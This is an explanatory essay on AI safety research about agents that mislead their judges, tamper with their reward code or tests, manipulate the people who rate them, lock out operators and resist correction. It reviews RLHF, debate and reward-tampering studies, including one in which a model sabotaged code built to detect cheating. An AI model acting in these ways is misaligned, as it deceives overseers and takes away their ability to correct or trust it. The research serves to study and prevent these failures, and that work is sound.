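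They are still useful. Suppose the owner would rate 1,000 misleading plans above the best honest one, and a new check catches 99 per cent of misleading plans. About ten survive, and the AI picks one of those. A second check that catches 99 per cent of the survivors leaves an average of 0.1, so the honest plan wins about nine times in ten. Five such checks would do equally well against a billion misleading plans. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of misleading plans.

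The calculation holds only if the checks fail independently. If a plan tampers with the camera, a second inspector who watches the same footage will probably make the same mistake as the first. Plans that pass one check are also a selected group, and the features that got them through may get them through the next. A check therefore adds most when it draws on a source of information that the others don't use.

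Holding a check back until the end also doesn't help much if the AI just looks for another plan after a failure. Proposing plans until the judge stops objecting is itself a search for a plan the judge will approve. Developers who retrain a system every time it fails an audit are running the same kind of search more slowly. An intermediate case is a system that learns something about its audits from its training data, though nobody trains it to pass them. Passing an audit is weaker evidence when more of this information has leaked into training.

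### Honest plans chosen for their appeal

Even if researchers solve deception in the narrow sense, so that the AI never says anything false or tries to give a false impression, the judge could still approve a bad plan because an honest description of it is appealing.

Suppose the AI tells the owner that it plans to seal her diamond in concrete for fifty years, and adds truthfully that the risk of theft will be close to zero. She approves without thinking of her daughter's wedding next summer, where she had meant to wear the diamond. She would have objected if anyone had mentioned it. This could happen even if the AI knew nothing about the wedding. If the designers choose the presentation that people approve most readily from a million truthful ones, they will tend to get one that doesn't bring the plan's drawbacks to mind.

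This could be called deception, but deception is difficult to define in a way that covers this case without asking too much of the AI. An AI cannot completely avoid misleading people, because almost any statement makes some of a listener's expectations more accurate and others less so. The true statement about theft, for example, may encourage the owner to believe that the plan is good in other ways too. The AI could try to avoid misleading her about anything important to her, but then it would have to know what is important to her, which is much of what the designers hoped to learn from her rating.

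An owner can fully understand an indirect plan and sincerely approve of it without having any idea where it will lead. For example, an AI might propose to study a question for ten years and then act on whatever it concludes. If the process would reach the same conclusion whatever values it started from, the owner's values have almost no influence on the outcome. An AI could find such a plan and describe it appealingly without saying anything false.

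A plan can be bad even if the judge honestly approves of it, because her approval is only one source of evidence about what she values. Other evidence includes the choices she makes, the things she regrets, what she concludes after calm reflection, and what the people around her consider good for her. Approval usually agrees with this other evidence well enough to be used in its place. But selecting hard for approval alone favours the unusual plans where the two disagree.

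The owner could also protect herself by asking the AI whether the plan has any consequence that she would object to if she thought of it. If the AI is honest and knows about the wedding, it has to tell her. People with an honest and very capable AI would presumably begin by asking which questions they might regret asking. Such questions would prevent many mistakes, but they stop working if the designers also select the AI's answers to them by how much people like those answers.

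### A robot hand in front of the camera

A robot trained on human opinions misled its judges in a much simpler way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF that OpenAI developed with DeepMind. People chose between pairs of short video clips, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

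In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, attributes the failure to people watching the robot from a single viewpoint. The anecdote follows several about agents that exploited video game scores, since having a person judge the agent's success seems a natural remedy for those cases.

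The evaluators had the right standard, and nothing suggests they were careless, but they couldn't see depth in a flat picture from one angle. The robot could mislead them without knowing anything about evaluators or cameras, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour wins approval. Holding a hand in front of an object is presumably easier to learn than grasping it.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for people to estimate depth. Giving evaluators the information they lack is more useful than telling them to be careful. But the researchers could add the right cue only because they had discovered what was wrong, and that discovery may be the hardest part when a plan is too large for anyone to examine.

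### Experiments on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether something similar happens when the judge is reading text. They examined whether ordinary training on human feedback unintentionally makes a language model more convincing without making it more correct.

The experiment used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, too little time to read all of it carefully. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with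 Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. For each task, the evaluators assessed the answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

The training rewards imitated human judgement in three ways. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and another learned from people's assessments of arguments in this task. There was too little human data for programs, so programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. This rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

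| Training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Real accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The paper uses the experiment as an example of how training on a flawed reward can push a model into a different and worse style of behaviour. After training, the models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs became harder to read and passed more of the evaluators' own tests.

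Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people could not account for the result. Evaluators were not trying less hard either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. A detection method that uses patterns in a model's internal activity to recognise deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did little better than chance on the misleading models.

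In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. On the reading task, the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, they found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

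They then switched to a newer language model that could handle the full passage, gave the passage to both it and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the other changes but again cut the passage short for the language model and withheld it from the reward model, the language model learned little beyond guessing. But its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, which makes the original result look fragile.

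The reanalysis also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, where the flaw was less severe, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test what happens without the cuts. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They also report that the original researchers consider the missing information a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

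I would not conclude from this that people were never misled.

The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers after the model's training, but it is unclear how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Neither the model nor the reward model had seen the text, so the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not reward correct answers. Training could therefore improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. Neither experiment tested the more worrying case, in which the model knows the right answer and the judge cannot check it.

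*Machine Bullshit* (2025) counted four kinds of misleading language in models' answers before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After training, more than 80 per cent of answers got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48 per cent. In a test called Marketplace, all four kinds became substantially more common. The increase in paltering is a small, measured example of how approval can reward statements that are literally true but misleading.

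### Helping the judge

The white lines worked because they gave people information they had lacked. Researchers have tried to do the same for difficult questions by having AI systems explain, criticise or argue. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

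Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler help in a more everyday situation, where people know that an AI is usually but not always right. They gave 192 participants four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants answered alone, questioned the AI, then answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers.

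People's accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by agreeing with the AI every time. Reading both arguments gave no significant overall advantage. It did help when the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and showed no clear sign of resisting it more when it was wrong. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate than the other group's. So reading both arguments may have made people more sceptical of the AI without making them much better at recognising its mistakes.

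In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research an AI's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not the AI guided their research. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AI systems learn more.

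Debate did better than consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges, though the AI judges may have known more about COVID-19.

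*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, with 507 human judges. It used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

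Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, where judges heard a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is not a significant change. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the two groups ended only about nine points apart.

Combining judgements helped further. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time. But only 28 per cent of judgements reached that level of confidence, so a designer who relied on them would have no verdict in most cases.

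The results are less encouraging for AI judges of debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the other large models showed no significant change. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In panels of copies of one model, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that alone held the wrong one. The opposite happened in panels of different models, which fits the earlier point that checks are most useful when they fail in different ways.

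Even after a debate, individual people were still wrong about 42% of the time. These experiments measured accuracy on questions chosen by researchers, with debaters that had not trained against the judges. An agent that searches for highly rated plans will concentrate on cases where its judge is wrong, so average accuracy may be a poor guide to the plan it selects. Training debaters has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues mention one experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, training by debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the intended task) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

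Methods that help judges today may also stop working as the agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

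## Taking control of the rating itself

An agent that fools the vault's owner still depends on her judgement for its rating. If it can access the computer that stores the rating, it can bypass her judgement and change the number directly.

### Maximising what a box reports

Suppose the designers encode the owner's standards in a program, called the box, that checks the state of the vault each day and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The agent does not know how the box works, but it learns from experience to predict the box's output and chooses the plan with the highest predicted output.

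At first this makes the agent a good guard, since guarding the diamond is the only way it knows to get high numbers. Then it learns that the box is a program on a computer within its reach. If it guards the diamond, it expects the box to report 0.95 a day. If it replaces the program with one that always reports 1, it expects 1 a day, whatever happens to the diamond. Both predictions are correct and the second number is higher, so the agent replaces the program. It may understand that its owner wants the diamond kept safe, but this knowledge affects its choice only when it helps predict what the box will report.

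MIRI imagines designers building an intelligent box that punishes attempts to modify it. If the box reports 0 forever after catching the agent, the agent will tamper only when its chance of success is above 95 per cent. This protects the diamond from a clumsy agent, but not from one that has learned to outwit the box. The agent may also behave well throughout training and take control only after deployment, which MIRI calls a "treacherous turn".

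An agent has more to gain from taking control of its reward if the reward has no upper limit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical automated system administrator that notices a variable in the computer's memory that almost perfectly matches its reward. Changing this variable can raise its reward many orders of magnitude above the usual range. If success would bring 1,000 times the reward of honest work and failure would bring nothing, a chance of success just above one in 1,000 makes the attempt worthwhile. The administrator then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can bring its reward back down. An agent can therefore have a reason to lock its operators out even if it has no interest in power for its own sake.

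Everitt and colleagues also mention similar real cases. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

### Judging the future by present standards

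Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in 2011, the observation-utility agent. It predicts what the world will be like if it follows a plan, then scores that prediction with the box's current program, instead of predicting what the box will report. In the future where the agent has replaced the program, a thief has the diamond and a computer reports 1 every day. The current program's score depends on the diamond, so it might give that future a score of 0.05. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the box, even if nobody is guarding it.

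Two people step on their bathroom scales every morning. One wants the scales to read 70 kilograms, and the other wants to weigh 70 kilograms. Only the first gains anything by adjusting the dial, and locking the scales away would stop that person only until they found the key.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

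a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a starts at 1 and b at −1, because the user wants diamonds and no rocks. Two tiles on the grid control these settings, and the agent flips a setting between 1 and −1 by stepping on its tile. Suppose it can reach one diamond and two rocks. If it delivers only the diamond, it earns 1 per step. If it flips b and delivers everything, it earns 3 per step, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent does that. Under the present settings, however, the second future is worth 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that scores both futures with the present settings delivers the diamond and has nothing to gain by flipping b. Everitt and colleagues think that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to suggest this solution, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

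The agent needs access to the reward function itself, so that it can score futures it has never experienced. An agent that has only learned to predict its rewards from past experience is not safe, even though it looks very similar. After walking across the tiles by accident a few times, it will have data showing that a flipped setting can bring more reward. The better it predicts, the more likely it is to prefer plans that flip the setting.

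Dewey's agent does not need to know the right utility function from the start. It can assign probabilities to several candidates and revise those probabilities as it learns what people want. But its designers have to specify how observations should change the probabilities. If they let the agent maximise whatever the box turns out to reward, it will be no different from the first design.

Judging by present standards also makes corrections harder. If the designers discover a mistake in the reward function and want to change it, an agent that foresees how the change would affect its later behaviour has a reason to stop them, since its later self would no longer pursue what it values now. It would protect the function from its designers as well as from accidents and vandals.

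Everitt and colleagues consider an alternative, in which the agent plans as if its later self will always pursue the present goal. This agent has no reason to resist a correction, but it also has no reason to protect its goal. On the grid, it would walk straight over the tiles if they lay on the shortest route. An agent rewarded for each diamond might also start a diamond-making process that nobody could stop, even if it predicted that the user would want only a million diamonds and would then try to change its goal.

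### When the standard is a person

In these examples the box already contains the right standard. Keeping an agent from tampering with such a box is the easy problem of wireheading, and observation-utility agents solve it. The hard problem arises when the standard is in the mind of the agent's owner and nobody can write it into a box. The agent then has to refer to her standards without having a copy of them. If it defines them as "whatever she ends up approving of", it is again maximising an output it can tamper with, this time her approval. It could make her approval easier to get by changing her, for instance with a drug that leaves her wanting only more of the drug.

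The agent also has to work out which things are people. MIRI warns that object recognition that is only statistically good could lead back to wireheading. If a recogniser occasionally mistakes a mannequin for a person, an agent that searches for the easiest people to satisfy may look after mannequins.

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, is meant to turn the hard problem into the easy one by using Hugh's judgement the way Dewey's agent uses its box. This works only as well as Arthur's access to that judgement allows. Nobody has found a single design change that removes the difficulties of the hard problem in general.

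A sensible person does not count the pleasantness of a belief as evidence for it, because people who believed whatever was most pleasant would soon be badly wrong about the world. The part of an agent that models its owner's values needs similar protection, so that the agent does not come to think its owner wants less just because this would make her easier to satisfy.

Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. The easy problem is reward-function tampering, in which the agent changes the program that turns information into a reward, or changes the program's output.

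Feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with the human feedback that trains the reward function, corresponds to the hard problem. In one hypothetical example, an AI that runs a city uses a web form to learn what its citizens want. It discovers that it can submit the form itself any number of times, and soon approves all of its own actions. The 2021 version of the paper counts feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, because false feedback also corrupts the reward function, while an earlier version treated the two separately.

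In another version of the grid, the user's true values for a diamond and a rock are each 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can learn about them from an expert or a fool. The expert always answers correctly, and the fool says that both are worth 1. Suppose the agent can deliver one diamond and one rock. If it asks the expert, it delivers only what the user wants and gets an average reward of 1. If it asks the fool and its reward model treats the answer as correct, it delivers both and gets a reward of 2, so it prefers the fool even though the user then gets an average value of zero.

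Having the agent score the future with its present reward function doesn't reliably solve this. Everitt and colleagues imagine the expert and the fool chasing the agent around the grid to give it their feedback. An agent that wants to preserve its present estimate runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it adopts the correct values and then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it avoids the expert from then on.

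Input tampering, the remaining kind in their classification, falls outside the division into easy and hard problems. The agent changes the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function itself or the feedback. For instance, it might hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. This resembles the fake diamond that deceived the vault's owner, except that a program now judges the footage instead of the owner. Running predicted footage through today's program doesn't help, since it also gives the photograph a high score.

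One remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world rather than to its camera images. An agent that knows it has hung up a photograph will then recognize that the diamond may be gone, and give that future a low score. This works for tampering that the agent's model of the world represents correctly. But no model of the real world is perfect, so the agent could still favor plans whose deceptive effects its model leaves out. Input tampering therefore has its own easy and hard versions, depending on whether the agent's model represents the tampering correctly.

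AI safety researcher Michael Cohen makes a related objection in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He argues that an agent with a fixed reward function would create other agents to gain power and feed the first agent the observations its reward function scores highest. In his view, Everitt and colleagues' remedy for input tampering requires designers to give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write.

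### An agent inside the society that judges it

The easy problem can turn into the hard one even when there is no living judge to manipulate. Suppose the designers replace Christiano's idealised judge with an idealised society, whose verdict defines the agent's utility function. The definition never changes, and the verdict isn't stored on a computer where the agent could alter it. But the agent still has to estimate the verdict by reasoning about what the society would decide.

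The earlier worry that simulated people might let the AI in then becomes more specific. The agent reasons that the imagined society would realise it was in a thought experiment, and would simulate the real world to see what it was deciding about. That simulation would contain an exact copy of the agent. Suppose the copy could break out and take over the society's deliberations. Because it is an exact copy, it would make the same choice as the agent.

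If the agent decides to take control whenever it can, it should conclude that its copy has already done so and has produced a convenient verdict, perhaps that every possible world is perfect. The agent might expect a score of 0.6 from honest work under the society's uncorrupted verdict, but 1 if it decides to take control. It gains in the same way as the agent that replaced the program in the box, without touching any real computer.

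The designers could hope that the society never builds such copies, but the agent's safety would then depend on what imaginary people decide to do. It seems better for the agent to count only the effects its choices have on the real world, and to ignore their effects on its estimate of the verdict. It would then judge the takeover by the verdict it expected from an undisturbed society, and the takeover would gain it nothing.

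This rule resembles causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it would let the agent treat its own decision as evidence of a favorable verdict. The agent should still change its estimate when it understands the society better, so building it would also require a way to separate this learning from the influence of its own choices.

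### Can evidence show what a reward stands for?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from rewards can never separate the reward message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward when something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

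*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the argument does not depend on judges making mistakes. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

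The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses explain its past rewards equally well because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis, so the agent starts maximising the number the camera sees.

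Once the agent has written a 1 on the paper, it has to keep the 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible, which means preventing people who object from turning it off. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that the agent would act to reduce even a one-in-a-million chance of failure to one in ten million. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, and that humanity would lose.

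In outline, the argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its rewards, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands what it can gain by learning more.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the intended explanation of its rewards and against the physical one.
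4. It can test the two explanations at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible.

Cohen accepts that a program that has only ever played chess would probably violate the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. It is also hard to see how the program could use chess moves to test which hypothesis is true. But an agent that works in the real world already needs to know about computers and cameras, so explaining its reward in terms of physical hardware adds little to what it has to believe.

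The designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to indicate that these rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the second hypothesis would still fit this training, because the reward could be whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He concedes that many such lessons might make this hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it, and he would like researchers to investigate that possibility.

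The second assumption is not inevitable either, since Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates it. The fourth is weaker for an agent that cares only about the near future, because time spent on an experiment takes away a larger share of what it values. In his essay, Cohen gave a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignored his argument would violate at least one assumption. He described his estimates, which are judgements rather than measurements, as deliberately optimistic.

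The argument applies only if training produces an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward.

### Does training make reward the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily or for its own sake. Reward changes a neural network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter may strengthen its routines for recognising litter, moving towards it and putting it away, none of which has to represent reward. On this view, a reward function serves to shape the agent and should not be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

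Cohen answers with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must guess what earns points in a new game, test its guesses and act on the results. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. He thinks an agent that found this strategy effective in games would discover that it works elsewhere too. He concedes that a chess program could earn rewards superhumanly well by trying only to win at chess.

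Turner's side also points out that people do not generally try to maximise the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen replies that people are poor evidence about an agent whose goals come entirely from reinforcement, because people also have inborn drives. This reply weakens the comparison with people, but Cohen's video game argument proves less than he claims. It shows only that a capable agent must be able to work out what a score rewards. People do this whenever they learn a new game, and most do not go on to value points outside the game.

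Another reply to Turner concedes that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce agents that seek reward, but argues that feedback cannot discourage them. A robot that wants a clean street and an equally capable robot that wants high rewards earn the same amount as long as the rewards are accurate. If the sensor cannot detect litter under a mat, the second robot will hide litter there and may earn more. An accurate model of the process that issues the rewards will always predict them at least as well as a model of what the designers intended. So the designers cannot count on more feedback of the same kind to remove the second robot's motive.

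Supporters of Turner's position respond that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. A robot might come to care about clean streets before it knows anything about its training. By the time it understands where rewards come from, it may already behave in ways that earn them, leaving training little to change. A tentative counter-argument is that large neural networks may behave roughly as if all the hypotheses were present from the beginning, so the order of the evidence makes little difference. This may be truer of language models than of systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

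People also apply selection pressure when they keep the training methods that earn high rewards and discard the rest. In the discussion of *Reward is the optimization target*, a response to Turner, one participant concluded that this pressure was probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward.

The concession to Turner and the complaint about feedback both seem right. Feedback that fails to discourage reward-seeking does not by itself encourage it, so a robot may well end up caring about the street. But every mistake in the rewards gives some advantage to a system that models the rewards themselves, and human ratings contain many mistakes. Designers could punish a system whenever it alters the circuit that delivers its reward, but this would not teach it to avoid manipulating the people who supply the ratings.

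### Language models that altered their scoring

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. In an early task, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the models a task that was not in their training, which let them edit a copy of the code that calculated their reward.

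The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained to cheat never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained models not to cheat on the early tasks, tampering became less common but did not disappear. The rates were very low and the models are now old, but the experiment showed that training on milder cheating can lead a model to tamper with its reward even if it has never practised tampering.

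Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied more realistic training in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to end the test program early with the exit code for success, so the scorer recorded a pass whether or not the solution worked.

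The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The model earned its rewards by similar tricks in both cases but learned different things from them. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes a system without determining what it cares about, but it is no reason to expect good results.

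In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked. However, the scoring did not involve a human judge.

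## Changing the person who judges

An agent that can't change the stored rating may still be able to change the person who gives it. MIRI calls this the human manipulation problem, and suggested the example of a drug that leaves people wanting only more of it.

Some invented scores show what the agent's choice depends on. The agent can give the vault's owner ordinary help or drug her. Each plan has two scores out of 10, one by her current standards and one by the standards she will have after the agent carries out that plan.

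| Plan | Score by her present standards | Score by her later standards | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary help | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| The drug | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that uses her present standards helps her, while one that uses her later standards drugs her, correctly predicting that she will be more satisfied. Adding the two scores favours ordinary help, but only because the sum counts each set of standards once. If she instead gives a score every day, with one day under her present standards and n days under her later ones, help totals 7 + 7n and the drug totals 10n. By the third later day the drug is ahead by 30 to 28, and its lead grows every day after that.

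If the agent always used her present standards, it would reject the drug, but it would also reject changes she would be glad of. Suppose she finds chamber music dull, and a year of lessons would score 2 by her present standards and 9 by the standards she would have afterwards. Ordinary help scores 7 by her present standards, so the agent never offers the lessons. It rejects the drug for the same reason, since both score low now and high later.

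If her present standards include a wish to learn new things, she would give the lessons more than 2. This works for learning that she can recognise as worthwhile in advance. It works less well when she needs to learn that she is wrong about something, because the correct view looks mistaken by her present standards.

### A model of people who change

Most methods of aligning AI systems with people's wishes treat those wishes as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. To this they add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything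 that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in state s while the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. Every θ has its own reward function R_θ, so one person can score the same step differently at different times.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them and gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each further one a score of 100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his earlier views. Bob now wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he comes to believe it, but as a believer he would want to see it always, even if he stopped believing. No policy, or rule for choosing actions,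 is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous. An algorithm can work out the best policy by either standard, but somebody has to decide which standard it should use.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose standards score each step | What it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Changing people so that they give higher scores, if enough time remains for the change to pay off |
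| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost any change that leaves people pleased, since their earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Holding people to their starting views, or making them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Influence that these standards favour, but no help in improving on them |
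| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided that the AI does not alter how their standards develop | No influence at all, and often no action either |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever this set favours, which may include leading the person away from it |
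| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Only policies that none of these sets scores lower than doing nothing |

Some existing methods approximate one of these objectives, though nobody chose it. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning usually counts clicks as they happen, which is roughly real-time reward. With Bob, such a system would accept a loss of 100 on the first step, break even on the second and be 100 ahead on the third, just as the drug overtook ordinary help after a few days.

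Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF for language models to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Under this objective, converting Bob is worthwhile even in a single step, because he is already a believer when he does the scoring. The comparison is loose, and they also list RLHF as an example of myopic reward.

Training a reward model first and optimising it afterwards can amount to initial reward. If Bob is already a believer when the designers ask for his opinions, the AI will keep him a believer and convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the AI's influence will keep his answer the same.

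Even an agent that uses a person's initial standards can have a reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. Living as a poet then changes his mind about poetry, and he gives every further step a score of −10. The AI continues to encourage him because it still uses the standards he had when he wanted to be a poet.

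### How far ahead the agent looks

Changing a person often takes time and lowers the agent's reward at first. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may never find a plan to do so, or may find that the plan doesn't increase its total reward. The agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, affects whether influence is worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues prove that changing a person's standards is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best the agent can achieve without it. The proof covers simple cases in which the person has two possible sets of standards, each action has only one possible outcome, and the change cannot be undone. The drug meets the condition because the average reward is 10 a day with it and at most 7 without it.

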